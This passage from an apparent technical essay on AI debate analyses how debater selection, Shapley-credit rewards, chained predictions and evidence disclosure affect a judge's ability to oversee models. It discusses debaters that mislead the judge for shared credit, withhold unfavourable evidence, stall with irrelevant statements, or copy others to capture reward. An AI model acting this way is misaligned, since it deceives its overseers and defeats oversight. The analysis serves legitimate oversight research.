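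*Restricted Strong Convexity Implies Weak Submodularity* (2016) gives a three-predictor example in which two predictors selected greedily can explain an arbitrarily small share of what the best pair explains. With one choice of numbers, the greedy pair explains about 5% of the variation, while the best pair explains all of it.

A developer could try to avoid this by testing debaters in pairs before stopping. That would work for B and C, but complementary groups can be larger. Johnson and colleagues describe a set of predictors in which leaving out any one reduces R² from 1 to nearly 0. If such a set had ten members, testing pairs or triples would reveal nothing. Chen and Waggoner prove that this difficulty is general. When signals are complements, an algorithm that can learn a group's value only by asking for it can't guarantee any fixed fraction of the best achievable value unless it asks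 about exponentially many groups.

### How far greedy selection can be trusted

The mathematical term for diminishing returns of this kind is submodularity. A score is submodular if a newcomer never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group contained in it. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced the submodularity ratio, γ, to measure how close a score comes to this. For a group L that is already present and a set S of newcomers, they divide the sum of the newcomers' separate gains by their joint gain:

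(sum over each x in S of [f(L ∪ {x}) − f(L)]) / [f(L ∪ S) − f(L)]

Here f is the score, and L ∪ S is the group after everyone in S has joined. The submodularity ratio is the smallest value of this fraction over the relevant groups L and sets S of up to k newcomers. If this ratio is never below 1, the score is submodular.

In the counterexample, if L is A alone and S is B and C, then B and C would separately add 0.019 and 0 to the squared score, but together they add 0.64, so the fraction is 0.03.

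Das and Kempe prove that greedy selection of k predictors achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best R² that any k predictors could reach. This guarantees 63% at γ = 1 but only 3% at γ = 0.03, though the actual result can be much better than the guarantee. If the counterexample allows only two debaters, greedy selection takes A and B, whose squared score is 0.38. The best pair is B and C, with 0.64, even though A is the best debater alone. Greedy selection therefore achieves 59% of the best result.

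Computing γ requires knowing the judge's standard and testing many groups. Das and Kempe also give a lower bound on γ that doesn't depend on the standard, the smallest eigenvalue of the predictors' correlation matrix. For two debaters who each know one direction, this bound is 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between their directions. It is 1 at 90 degrees, 0.5 at 60 degrees and only 0.015 at 10 degrees. Greedy selection is therefore fairly safe among debaters whose knowledge is very different, whatever the judge's standard.

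Greedy selection can do well even when the limit is low. If w lay midway between B and C, each would capture nearly all of it alone, and the fraction for the two would be 1.98. In Das and Kempe's experiments on two real data sets and an artificial one, the predictors overlapped so heavily that the eigenvalues were close to zero, yet γ was much larger and greedy selection often did very well. This is some reason to think severe complementarity may be uncommon in practice. However, these were ordinary regression problems, and knowledge deliberately divided among specialists may behave differently.

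### When returns do diminish

Young's claim is true when the debaters' contributions are perpendicular. Debater j then adds ηⱼ² to the squared score no matter when it joins, and the greedy ordering puts the largest of these amounts first. The gain in the score itself is ηⱼ² divided by the sum of the old and new scores. As debaters join, the numerator never rises and the denominator never falls, so no debater's gain is larger than the previous one's.

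It is also true if the debaters share some general knowledge and have perpendicular specialities. The first to join brings the shared knowledge and its own speciality, and each later debater brings only a speciality. Young expects something similar of models fine-tuned from a common base. But the argument fails if a question depends on how two specialities interact, as when one debater knows a drug's effects and another knows what else the patient takes.

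More generally, Johnson and colleagues explain that R² is submodular exactly when no predictor acts as a suppressor for another, whichever predictors are already in the model. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) calls this condition "rather strong".

A calculation for two debaters who each know one direction shows how strong the diminishing-returns condition is. If the directions are an angle θ apart and both have positive components along w, the debaters' squared scores show diminishing returns only if the weaker debater scores at least tan(45° − θ/2) times as much as the stronger one. This minimum ratio is 27% at 60 degrees, 58% at 30 degrees and 84% at 10 degrees. So if two debaters know nearly the same thing but one scores noticeably lower, their information is complementary, as in the counterexample, where C scores nothing and B scores 0.14.

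Chen and Waggoner investigate whether some decision problem can always make a given set of signals substitutes, and their answer is largely negative. A developer therefore cannot count on finding a scoring method that turns complements into substitutes.

One stopping rule that is safe for any kind of information is to stop when the gap between the current score and 1 is smaller than the cost of another debater. In the counterexample, the gap after A is 0.40, eight times the cost, so the developer would continue. However, a developer who follows this rule may keep paying for debaters who can't close the gap.

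Another option is to start with all the debaters and remove the least useful one at each step. Removing A, B or C from the full group would lower the value of the outcome by 0.20, 0.40 or 0.38 respectively, so with a penalty of 0.05 per debater, all three would stay. But this method can fail too. If one debater is nearly sufficient alone and twenty others together can replace it, it looks redundant at the start and may be removed first.

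### Dividing the credit

Developers who train debaters need a reward for each one as well as a score for the group. This table shows how much each debater in the counterexample adds to the score in every possible order.

| Order of joining | A's gain | B's gain | C's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| A, C, B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| B, C, A | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
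| C, A, B | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Each order adds up to 1, but B's share ranges from 0.02 to 0.80. The averages in the last row are the debaters' Shapley values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. In general, debater i's Shapley value is

φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the value of group S, and |S| is the number of debaters in it. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. This is the only rule that satisfies all four properties listed in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020). Debaters who always contribute equally receive equal credit, and those who never contribute receive none. The credits add up to the group's total value.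 If two games are added together, each debater's credits from the two games are added too.

In the geometric model, the rule makes more sense when applied to the squared score. A's knowledge is perpendicular to everything B and C know, yet A's gain in the table varies with the order, from 0.20 to 0.60. On the squared score, A adds 0.36 in every order. B adds 0.019 if it joins before C and 0.64 if it joins after, averaging 0.33. C adds 0.62 if it joins after B and nothing if it joins before, averaging 0.31. The credits still add up to 1, and C receives nearly as much as B although it scores zero alone.

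### Shapley credit as a training reward

The main attraction of Shapley credit as a reward is that a debater gains nothing by waiting. If developers instead rewarded each debater for the rise in score when it spoke, B and C would each want to speak after the other. Chen and Waggoner prove that this happens in prediction markets, which pay traders for improving a forecast. Traders whose information is strongly complementary delay revealing it for as long as possible in every equilibrium, while traders who hold strong substitutes reveal it immediately.

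Shapley credit would also remove the specialists' reason to stay silent in the ward example, where they shared a prize for the right diagnosis. If the hospital instead paid each specialist the Shapley value of the result they announce, a specialist would earn 0.083 by announcing alone, 0.125 if one colleague also announced and 0.25 if both did. Silence would earn nothing, so announcing would be better whatever the others did.

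Copying is a more serious problem. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes Shapley credit for training several language models that work together, and incorrectly claims that duplicating another agent's work earns almost no credit. Two debaters with identical knowledge receive identical credit, so if another debater copied A in the counterexample, each would receive 0.18. The copier would take half of A's reward without adding anything to the score.

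A debater can also gain credit by copying itself. Han and colleagues prove that if a score is submodular, a participant who enters twice under different names never loses Shapley credit and may gain some. For instance, if two debaters hold the same knowledge, worth 0.36, each receives 0.18. If one of them enters twice, the 0.36 is split equally among three entrants, and the debater with two entries receives 0.24.

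Complementary information can reverse this incentive. If B entered the counterexample twice, its total credit would fall from 0.33 to 0.23, because C would be more likely to join after one of B's copies and receive the large gain. Han and colleagues show that under a related measure, the Banzhaf value, a participant's total credit stays the same when it makes one copy of itself, but Banzhaf credits don't generally add up to the group's score.

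Shapley credit also takes a lot of computation, because it requires a score for every possible group. Three debaters form eight groups, counting the empty one, and ten form 1,024. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) describes its training method as based on Shapley values but the full calculation as intractable. The method instead removes one worker at a time and measures how the result changes. This leave-one-out credit can be very different from Shapley credit. In the counterexample, it would be 0.36, 0.64 and 0.62 on the squared score. These add up to 1.62 because B and C each receive credit for most of the same gain. Two debaters with identical knowledge would both receive zero.

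Even this rough credit seems to help in training. The experiment used one model with 8 billion parameters as both a planner, which divided questions into subtasks, and the workers that carried them out. With individual credit, the model averaged 32.6 across four sets of questions, compared with 30.8 for the best comparison system without it. On one set, the score rose from 47.0 to 50.8, but only to 47.6 and 48.0 respectively when just the planner or just the workers received credit. These agents were cooperating and had no judge to persuade, so the result is weak evidence about debate. It also doesn't show that exact Shapley values would be better than the leave-one-out version.

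The biggest danger for debate is that Shapley credit rewards debaters for raising the group's score by any means. In the zero-sum game of Irving and colleagues, a debater who exposes a false claim gains and its opponent loses. Under Shapley credit, all the debaters can gain by misleading the judge, and one who corrects an inflated score lowers the total and may receive negative credit. Developers could avoid this by training on questions whose answers they already know and scoring the group on accuracy. This would reward honest criticism during training, but on questions where nobody can check the answer, the reward would again depend on the judge.

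## Debaters who pass on only their conclusions

Speaking order doesn't affect the pooled score, but it can matter a great deal when each speaker passes on only a conclusion, such as a single estimate. Even with two speakers, one order can lead to the exact answer while the other removes only half the error.

Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025), in *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, study this problem with cooperating agents rather than debaters. Each agent tries only to make its own prediction as accurate as possible, with no opponent to beat or judge to persuade, so any loss to the group comes from the narrow messages, not the agents' incentives.

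### How the agents learn

The agents try to predict a number, y, from a set of features, which are measurements that may be related to y. Each agent sees only some of the features. The agents act one after another, and each receives the predictions of certain earlier agents, called its parents. It combines these predictions with its own features in a weighted sum, choosing the weights that minimise the average squared error. It passes on only the resulting prediction, without its features or reasoning.

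Some AI systems have a similar structure. *Optimal Rates for Agentic Networked Information Aggregation* (Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Chain-of-Agents, which splits a long input among a chain of language models, each sending one message to the next. But those messages are text, so they can carry far more than a single number.

Squared error has the same geometry as the pooled score, which is why the squared pooled score matched R² in the previous section. Suppose y and the features all have mean zero and y has variance 1. If we treat each as a vector, with the average product of two quantities as their inner product, then y corresponds to the preference direction w, and the squared error of the best weighted sum is 1 minus the squared pooled score.

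An agent with one parent receives only its parent's prediction, which is a single vector in the subspace that the earlier agents' features span.

### Two agents, two orders

Kearns and colleagues give an example with two features. The first, x₁, is independent of y and has the same variance as y. The second is x₂ = y − x₁. Someone who sees both can add them to get y exactly.

The truck from the previous section fits this description if cargoes and empty trucks vary equally in weight. Suppose cargoes average 10 tonnes and empty trucks 8 tonnes, both with a standard deviation of 1 tonne. One agent knows this truck's empty weight, 9.5 tonnes, and another knows its loaded weight, 20 tonnes. The cargo therefore weighs 10.5 tonnes.

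If the agent with the empty weight speaks first, it predicts 10 tonnes, because the truck's own weight gives it no information about the cargo. The other agent sees that the loaded truck is 2 tonnes heavier than average. It can't tell how much of the excess is cargo, so it attributes half to the cargo and predicts 11. In symbols, its prediction is x₂/2 = (y − x₁)/2, which is wrong by (y + x₁)/2. The average squared error is 1/2, compared with 1 for always predicting the average.

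In the other order, the agent with the loaded weight speaks first and predicts 11. The agent with the empty weight can work out from this that the loaded weight is 20, and it subtracts 9.5 to get 10.5. In symbols, it doubles the prediction x₂/2 and adds x₁, which gives y, so the error is 0.

The bad order takes one more turn to reach the answer here. If the agent with the empty weight speaks again in a third turn, after hearing 11, it can do the same subtraction.

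This example depends on the empty weight giving no information at all about the cargo. If heavier trucks tended to carry slightly heavier cargoes, the first prediction might be 10.01 instead of 10. The next agent could magnify that tiny difference, recover the empty weight and get the exact answer. But this works only if nobody rounds the number, and it also magnifies any error, just as combining two nearly identical debaters did in the geometric model.

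Speaking order has a more robust effect when an agent knows several things. Suppose y = p + q. One agent knows p and n, and the other knows only q − n, where p, q and n are independent and have variance 1. If the agent with two facts speaks first, it reports p and leaves out n, because n by itself doesn't help predict y. The other agent can then add only half of q − n, and the error is 1/2. In the reverse order, the agent that knows n can remove it from what it hears, and the error is 0. Slightly different correlations would hardly change this difference, because one prediction can't convey p and n separately.

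### Three agents, six orders

The two-feature example is the shortest in a family that Kearns and colleagues use to prove their lower bounds. Each example in the family has k independent quantities, z₁ to z_k, each with variance 1, and y is the last of them, z_k. The first feature is x₁ = z₁, and each later one is the difference between neighbours, xᵢ = zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁. The features add up to y, but only x_k is informative alone. The feature before it helps only an agent that has already heard something about x_k, and so on down the chain.

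With three features, one for each agent, the error after everyone has spoken once is as follows.

| Speaking order | Final error |
|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 1/2 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | 1/2 |
| x₂, x₃, x₁ | 1/2 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1/3 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 1/3 |
| x₃, x₂, x₁ | 1/5 |

The pooled error is 0, but even the best order leaves some error. If the agent with x₃ takes one more turn after that order, the error falls to 0, after four turns in all. If the agents instead keep repeating the order x₁, x₂, x₃, the error is 1/2 after one round, 1/3 after two and 1/11 after three (nine turns).

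### How quickly a long chain recovers

Kearns and colleagues prove that a long enough chain makes up for a bad order. Suppose a chain has D agents, and any M consecutive agents see all the features between them. For example, M is 10 if ten agents each hold one feature and speak in rotation. The last agent's squared error then exceeds that of the best weighted sum of all the features by at most a constant times M/√D, where the constant depends on the size of the features and of the weights in that sum.

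The proof starts from the fact that an agent can always repeat its parent's prediction, so the error never rises along the path. By Pythagoras's theorem, the average squared difference between one prediction and the next equals the fall in error between them, so the predictions hardly change if the error hardly falls. An agent's mistakes are also uncorrelated with every feature it sees, because otherwise it could have improved its prediction by changing that feature's weight.

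We can divide the path into about D/M blocks of M agents each. The total fall in error can't exceed the starting error, so in at least one block the error falls by no more than about M/D of the starting error. The predictions barely change across that block, so its last agent's mistakes must be almost uncorrelated with every feature that anyone in the block saw. Between them, the agents in the block saw all the features. A weighted sum whose mistakes are uncorrelated with all the features is the best one possible, so this agent's prediction must be close to the best. The small changes across the M agents add up to at most a constant times √(M × M/D), or M/√D, and the error can't rise afterwards.

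Kearns and colleagues show a lower bound on the error when the agents repeat the order x₁ to x_k. After p rounds, the error is at least 1/(p + 1), as long as p is less than k. Each round brings only one more of the z quantities into the prediction. Here M is k and D is pk, so the bound is of order M/D.

They also prove a lower bound for networks of any shape in which each agent sees one feature. A network's depth is the number of agents on its longest path. For any depth D, there is a problem with D + 1 features that someone who saw them all could solve perfectly. No agent in a network of depth D can get its error below 1/(D + 1) on that problem, however many agents there are and however they are arranged.

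For example, suppose one agent is a hub that sees one feature and hears a prediction directly from every other agent. The depth is only 2, so in the worst case the hub's error is at least 1/3. In the three-feature problem, the agents with x₁ and x₂ would both predict 0, and only the agent with x₃ would give the hub any information. A judge who hears each debater's conclusion once, all at the same time, is in much the same position as the hub. Adding debaters wouldn't help if each gave only a conclusion.

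### Closing the gap

The upper bound of M/√D and the lower bound of M/D were far apart. In August 2026, *Optimal Lower Bounds for Networked Information Aggregation* (Pal, 2026) raised the lower bound for the repeating chain from 1/(p + 1) to 1/(36√p), which is larger once there are many rounds. The new bound covers only the first k − 1 rounds, a depth of less than M², although Pal presents it as settling how the error depends on depth. A different rate applies beyond that.

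Bateni and colleagues found that rate a few weeks later. They prove that the excess error is at most a constant times M²/D, and they construct problems whose error is of that order at any depth of M² or more, so the bound is tight up to constants. At smaller depths, the error can stay at or above a fixed constant.

They prove their upper bound by applying the earlier argument to its own result. The error is already small by the middle of the path, so it can fall only a little in the second half. Across some block in that half, the error must therefore fall even less than the original argument guaranteed, and the last agent is correspondingly closer to the best prediction.

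The hard problems for the lower bound use nearly identical features. Each feature points in a slightly different direction from the one before, so each agent can remove only a tiny part of the remaining error.

If each agent holds one feature and they speak in rotation, M is the number of agents and D/M is the number of rounds. The worst-case error is then on the order of the number of agents divided by the number of rounds. For ten agents, this guarantee becomes useful only after about ten rounds, or 100 turns.

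Two qualifications make the result less discouraging. The constant in the proven lower bound is 1/(1280π²), or about 0.00008, so the theorem shows how the worst-case loss scales but not that it is large. The hard problem also changes with the depth. For any single fixed problem, Bateni and colleagues prove that the excess error eventually shrinks by at least a constant factor every M agents, which is much faster than M²/D.

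Experiments by Kearns and colleagues also suggest that ordinary data are much easier than the worst case. They arranged 50 agents in a chain and gave each a random selection of the features. In one data set, the task was to predict a wine's quality score from 11 measurements, and in the other it was to predict the energy use of appliances from 26 measurements of household conditions. On the wine data, the chain quickly approached the accuracy of a model with all the features, even when each agent saw only 10% of them. The same happened on the appliance data, except when each agent saw only 10% of the features, where 50 agents weren't enough. In trees where predictions flowed from the leaves to the root, an agent's accuracy depended closely on how many agents fed into it, which the worst-case theory doesn't predict.

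The same limits apply to yes-or-no questions, which are closer to what a judge decides. *Networked Information Aggregation for Binary Classification* (Bateni, Hadizadeh and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that predict the probability of a yes. Each agent passes on the logarithm of the odds, because weighted sums work properly on that scale but not on probabilities. The paper obtains the same upper and lower bounds that Kearns and colleagues had for predicting numbers, and the later work improved both to M²/D.

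### Choosing who speaks when

These results take the speaking order as given. Bateni, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation*, ask what a designer could achieve by choosing that order. The designer also decides which one of d features each agent sees and whose predictions it hears.

If every agent has only one parent, good design helps but can't guarantee the exact answer. A designer who knows how the features relate to y can bring the worst-case error at depth D down to 1/(D + 1), once the features and weights are on a standard scale. The designer does this greedily, choosing at each step the feature most correlated with the remaining error, relative to the feature's size. But with three or more features, some problems have an error of at least 1/(640D) whatever the order, so no finite depth gives the exact answer on every problem.

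In the three-feature example, the greedy method starts with the best order, x₃, x₂, x₁. At the fourth turn it picks x₂ again, because x₂ correlates most strongly with the remaining error, and the error falls to 1/9. Choosing x₃ would have reduced the error to 0. The greedy method misses this choice because it doesn't account for how the next agent could reweight the prediction it receives.

When each agent can hear two parents, by contrast, a designer can guarantee the best possible prediction with a number of agents proportional to d². The required depth is proportional to d if the designer knows how the features relate to y, and to d log d if the same network has to work for every problem. Bateni and colleagues prove that no design can do better by more than a constant factor. If each agent has three parents and the designer knows how the features relate to y, a depth of exactly d is enough.

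These networks still pass on only predictions, so narrow messages don't necessarily prevent a group from pooling what it knows. But the networks may not be practical. The construction with two parents needs a very large number of agents because it replaces each three-parent agent with a collection of small networks running in parallel. The hub example also shows that hearing many predictions doesn't help if the network is too shallow.

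### Agreement without accuracy

The agents so far can only form weighted sums, so better reasoners might avoid these losses. An older body of theory considers ideal reasoners, who are honest, begin with the same probabilities for everything, receive different evidence and update their beliefs perfectly by Bayes's rule.

Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two such people can't agree to disagree. If their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, then the estimates must be equal. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis studied how people reach this point by taking turns to announce their estimates, each revising theirs after hearing the other's. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) explains a later result by Scott Aaronson. He showed that the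 amount of communication needed for approximate agreement depends only on how close the estimates must be and how reliably they must get that close, regardless of how much the two people know.

None of these theorems implies that the shared estimate is any good, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recognised. The simplest example uses the XOR of two bits, which is 1 only when the bits differ. Two debaters each see a different toss of a fair coin and must estimate the probability that the tosses differ. Whatever a debater has seen, the other toss is equally likely to match it or not, so both say 1/2. Neither learns anything from this, because the other would have said 1/2 whatever they had seen. They will therefore go on saying 1/2 forever, although their two observations together determine the answer.

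Further turns repaired the bad order in the truck example, but they can't help here. Kearns and colleagues extend their guarantee from weighted sums to more flexible models such as neural networks, but they compare the result with the best sum of separate functions, each using only the features that one agent sees. For XOR, the best such sum is a constant 1/2, which the group matches immediately and never improves on.

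A slight bias in one coin also breaks the XOR example if the debaters can state their estimates exactly. Suppose the first debater's coin lands heads 51% of the time. The second debater then says 0.49 after seeing heads and 0.51 after seeing tails, which reveals its toss. But if the debaters round to the nearest tenth, both numbers become 0.5 and neither debater learns anything. The rounded version is probably more realistic, since a language model's stated probabilities are unlikely to be reliable to the second decimal place.

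### When agreement can be trusted

Frongillo and colleagues identify a condition under which agreement does imply accuracy. The two people's evidence must be substitutes, and must remain so after any amount of conversation. Formally, suppose the conversation has narrowed one person's possible evidence to a set S and the other's to a set T. For every such pair of sets, learning the first person's exact evidence must reduce the average squared error at least as much for an outsider who knows only S and T as for someone who also knows the second person's exact evidence. They call this condition rectangle substitutes because S and T mark out a rectangle in a table of all possible combinations of evidence.

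XOR fails the condition badly. Learning the first toss reduces the average squared error by 1/4 for someone who already knows the second toss, but doesn't reduce it at all for someone who knows neither.

Frongillo and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, two people who nearly agree are both close to the estimate they would reach by sharing all their evidence. Suppose the quantity they are estimating lies between 0 and 1, and let ε be a quarter of the average squared difference between their estimates. Then each person's average squared distance from the fully informed estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3).

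This guarantee is numerically weak. It ensures a typical error of at most 0.1 only when ε is as small as one billionth, which means that the two debaters' estimates typically differ by about 0.00006. The bound covers the worst case, and ordinary conversations may do much better, but the theorem doesn't justify trusting two debaters just because their answers are within a few percentage points of each other.

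If the evidence violates the condition by at most δ, the bound rises by only δ. In the XOR example, δ and the debaters' average squared error are both 1/4, so the error equals the theorem's bound.

The condition also affects when it is safe to end a discussion. Frongillo and colleagues show that if it holds, people who come close to agreement stay fairly close however long they continue. Without it, they may agree for a long time and then suddenly diverge. In the repeating chain with ten features, the first nine agents all predict 0, and only the tenth adds any information. A judge who stopped after several identical answers in a row would miss the tenth agent's prediction.

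Real AI systems aren't perfect Bayesians, but this may not be a serious objection. Kearns and colleagues describe recent work in which Natalie Collina and others prove similar agreement and accuracy results under much weaker requirements. The predictions must satisfy certain calibration conditions, which roughly means they must be right on average across specified groups of cases. Developers can enforce such conditions in training. The need for substitutes is harder to remove because it concerns the evidence, not the quality of the reasoning.

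A judge who suspects that the evidence is complementary can ask for the evidence itself. In the XOR example, if one debater stated its toss instead of its estimate, that single bit would let the other debater work out the answer. A more detailed conclusion sometimes works just as well. If each specialist in the ward example gave a probability for all four diseases instead of naming one, the disease with a probability of zero would reveal that specialist's test result.

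## Debaters who can hold back what they know

A debater that wants to win may withhold some of its evidence, even if the judge asks for evidence instead of conclusions. Young claims that debate forces disclosure, but his proof leaves out the payoffs this claim depends on. Older work in economics finds that competition reliably reveals information only under conditions that debaters with private knowledge often fail to meet. When debaters can withhold evidence, speaking order can matter even if they are free to share all of it.

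### Whether debate forces disclosure

Young's Proposition 15 uses the earlier example in which each debater holds half of what matters. Both know one direction that is irrelevant to the judge's standard. A alone knows a second direction, B alone knows a third, and the standard lies halfway between those two. Young argues that both must reveal their private knowledge, because a debater that withheld it would lose to its opponent's argument.

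The proof never states what the debaters receive for winning, losing or contributing, so it doesn't yet establish what they will do. Suppose the judge scores each debater's own output and declares the higher one the winner. A debater that withholds its private direction can offer only the irrelevant one, which scores 0. If it discloses, it beats a silent opponent and ties with one that also discloses. If it withholds, it ties with a silent opponent and loses to one that discloses. Disclosure is therefore better whatever the opponent does, and the judge can then combine the two contributions. With these payoffs, Young's conclusion is correct.

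Other payoffs reverse this result. In the ward example, the specialists shared a prize for the right diagnosis, and each did better by staying silent. Proposition 15 is also an easy case because each debater's private knowledge helps its own side, while debaters have the strongest reason to hide facts that hurt their side.

### The classical argument and its conditions

In a model where information is verifiable, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find that competition between interested parties is sometimes not needed, and sometimes not enough, to bring out all the relevant information. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* examines the conventional view that competition does bring it all out.

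For example, suppose debater A argues that a bridge is safe and has an inspection report that grades it from 1 to 5, with each grade equally likely. A can show the report or stay silent, but can't forge it, and it wants the judge to estimate as high a grade as possible. If the judge took silence to mean the average grade, 3, A would show a 4 or a 5 and hide anything lower. A sceptical judge would realise this and lower the estimate after silence to 2, the average of 1, 2 and 3. But then A would rather show a 3, so silence would mean 1 or 2, and A would rather show a 2 as well. A therefore stays silent only when the grade is 1, so the judge always learns the grade, even without an opposing debater.

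This reasoning works only if the judge knows that A has the report. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that it does. If A hides grades of 1 and 2, silence usually means that A has no report, and the judge's best estimate of the grade after silence is about 2.6. A has no reason to show a 2, so it can keep hiding both bad grades. Milgrom and Roberts similarly find that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is strategically sophisticated and well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' preferences.

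Even a naive judge can learn the grade if A has an opponent with the same report. Suppose B wants a low estimate, and the judge believes the grade is 3 unless someone shows otherwise. A shows the report when the grade is 4 or 5, and B shows it when the grade is 1 or 2. If neither does, the grade is 3, as the judge assumed. Gentzkow and Kamenica attribute to Milgrom and Roberts the general principle that all the information is revealed if, whatever the facts are, some sender wants them known. Milgrom and Roberts find that when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the judge's need for sophistication and prior knowledge.

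However, wanting a fact known doesn't help a debater that can't prove it. If only A has the report and the grade is 2, B wants the judge to see the report but can't show it, so the naive judge will go on believing that the grade is 3. Opposed interests are therefore most effective at revealing facts that both debaters know, but the debate advantage comes only from facts that one debater knows and the other doesn't. This is a serious gap in any attempt to justify Proposition 15 by the classical argument.

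B can still be useful if it knows that A probably has a report, even without knowing the grade. B can point this out and ask A to produce the report, which makes the judge more suspicious if A stays silent. Developers could help by giving the judge a list of the documents that each debater received, but they can't easily make a similar list of what a language model learned in training.

### When competition prevents a joint answer

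Young recognises that competition can also do harm. In his Proposition 17, each debater either contributes its best private information to a joint answer or argues strategically for its own position. The judge's score is R if both contribute, P if both argue strategically and S if only one contributes, with R > P > S. Each debater's payoff is this score, plus a bonus λ if it argues strategically.

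Let R = 1, P = 0.7 and S = 0.2. A moves first and B sees what A did, so the way to solve the game is by backward induction, starting with B's choice:

- If A contributes, B receives 1 for contributing and 0.2 + λ for arguing strategically. It contributes if λ is below 0.8.
- If A argues strategically, B receives 0.2 for contributing and 0.7 + λ for arguing strategically. It argues strategically whatever the bonus.

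A can predict both responses. When λ is below 0.8, A gets 1 by contributing or 0.7 + λ by arguing strategically, so it contributes only if λ is below 0.3. When λ is above 0.8, B would take advantage of a contribution, so A doesn't make one.

The threshold of 0.3 is R − P, the amount a joint answer adds to the score. When debaters gain little from combining their knowledge, a very small bonus is therefore enough to stop them from doing so. If the joint answer added only 0.03, a bonus of 0.04 would prevent it.

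The result changes if both debaters choose at the same time. Both contributing is then an equilibrium up to λ = 0.8, because a debater that switched alone would receive 0.2 + λ instead of 1. But both arguing strategically is also an equilibrium at every λ, even zero, because a debater that contributed alone would lower the score to 0.2. The table gives the judge's score in each equilibrium, except those in which debaters choose at random.

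| Bonus λ | A moves first | Simultaneous moves |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 1 | 1 or 0.7 |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 or 0.7 |
| Above 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Which of the two simultaneous equilibria occurs depends on what the debaters expect of each other. A debater does better by contributing only if it thinks the other will contribute with a probability above (0.5 + λ)/1.3. This threshold is 38% with no bonus (λ = 0), 54% at λ = 0.2 and 77% at λ = 0.5.

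Young argues that moving in turn is a disadvantage here because it gives the first debater a reason not to contribute. This is true when the bonus is between 0.3 and 0.8. Below 0.3, moving in turn is an advantage, because A can contribute first and be sure that B will follow. The range from 0.3 to 0.8 depends on the assumption that a lone contribution is worse for the judge than none. If the judge could ignore a lone contribution, S would equal P, and joint contribution would fail at a bonus of 0.3 in both versions of the game.

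Above the threshold, the debaters aren't failing to coordinate, although Young calls the result a coordination failure. At λ = 0.5, each receives 1.2 when both argue strategically and 1 when both contribute. They reach the outcome they both prefer, which is worse for the judge.

This game also differs from the zero-sum game of 2018 because both debaters receive the judge's score, so both benefit when the judge gets a better answer. One way to make it zero-sum is to give each debater the difference between its payoff and its opponent's. The score then cancels out and only the bonus remains, so the threshold above which the bonus makes strategic argument the best choice falls from 0.3 to 0.

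Even so, the game doesn't show that competition in general prevents debaters from combining what they know. In the game, a debater receives the bonus for arguing strategically whether or not this persuades anyone. If debaters could win only by showing the judge something useful, competition would encourage them to contribute. Young suggests that combining knowledge may need weaker adversarial incentives than oversight does, or a cooperative arrangement. This is reasonable for games like his, but he gives no way to measure λ in actual training, so developers can't tell which side of the threshold they are on.

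### How many rounds a debate needs

In the round-by-round process from the geometric model (Young's Proposition 18), A absorbs one of B's private directions at a time, starting with the most relevant. This process can't start for most pairs of debaters, but it is easily fixed by letting B reveal any direction it knows and having A keep the part that is new to A. Every private direction, and every mixture of them, is the new part of some direction B knows, so B always has a suitable direction to reveal.

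The repaired process still needs only one round, because B can reveal a mixture of private directions. Suppose A scores 0.6 alone and the private information value η is also 0.6, spread equally over four private directions, so the judge's standard has a component of 0.3 along each. According to Young, knowledge spread this evenly is transferred at a steady rate, so η² would fall from 0.36 to 0.27, 0.18, 0.09 and finally 0 as B revealed the directions one at a time. Revealing an equal mixture of all four would instead transfer the whole 0.36 at once and raise A's score from 0.6 to 0.85.

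Young uses the slower schedule to predict how long debates should be. He expects short debates to be enough for models fine-tuned from a common base, which probably differ in only a few relevant directions. He expects longer debates to be proportionally more valuable for models with different pretraining data. Neither prediction follows if one round is always enough.

The predictions could still be right for a different reason. If B could reveal only one of the four original directions in each round, A's score would rise to 0.67, 0.73, 0.79 and 0.85, so all four rounds would be useful. Real debaters may face such a limit, because to reveal the ideal mixture, B must already know exactly how much weight the judge's standard gives to each of its private directions and fit them all into one message. The useful length of a debate would then depend on how much a message can carry, which Young's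 model doesn't include.

Proposition 19 covers the case where debater B reveals less than it could. Young defines the revelation rate γ as the squared relevance of what B reveals, divided by the highest squared relevance available to B. A fully honest debater has γ = 1, and one that reveals only irrelevant directions has γ = 0. Young proves that the transfer takes at most on the order of m/γ rounds, where m is the number of private directions. In the repaired model, B passes on at least a fraction γ of the remaining η² in each round, regardless of m. At γ = 0.5, η² falls from 0.36 to at most 0.18, then 0.09, then 0.045.

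Young also claims that if γ is zero, B can go on forever without transferring anything useful, but this is true only if B is allowed to repeat itself or say nothing. If B has four private directions and must reveal something new each time, it can reveal at most three irrelevant ones. The only direction left after that contains everything it was hiding.

So the number of private directions matters because it limits how long B can stall. In this model, a debate with m rounds would outlast any stalling. That probably helps little in practice, because a language model can produce an enormous number of statements that are true, new and irrelevant.

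Young links the two models by suggesting that γ is close to 1 when the bonus λ is below its threshold and falls towards zero above it. This is plausible, but he doesn't derive it, and the round-by-round model contains no payoffs from which to derive it.

### A judge who can hear only two arguments

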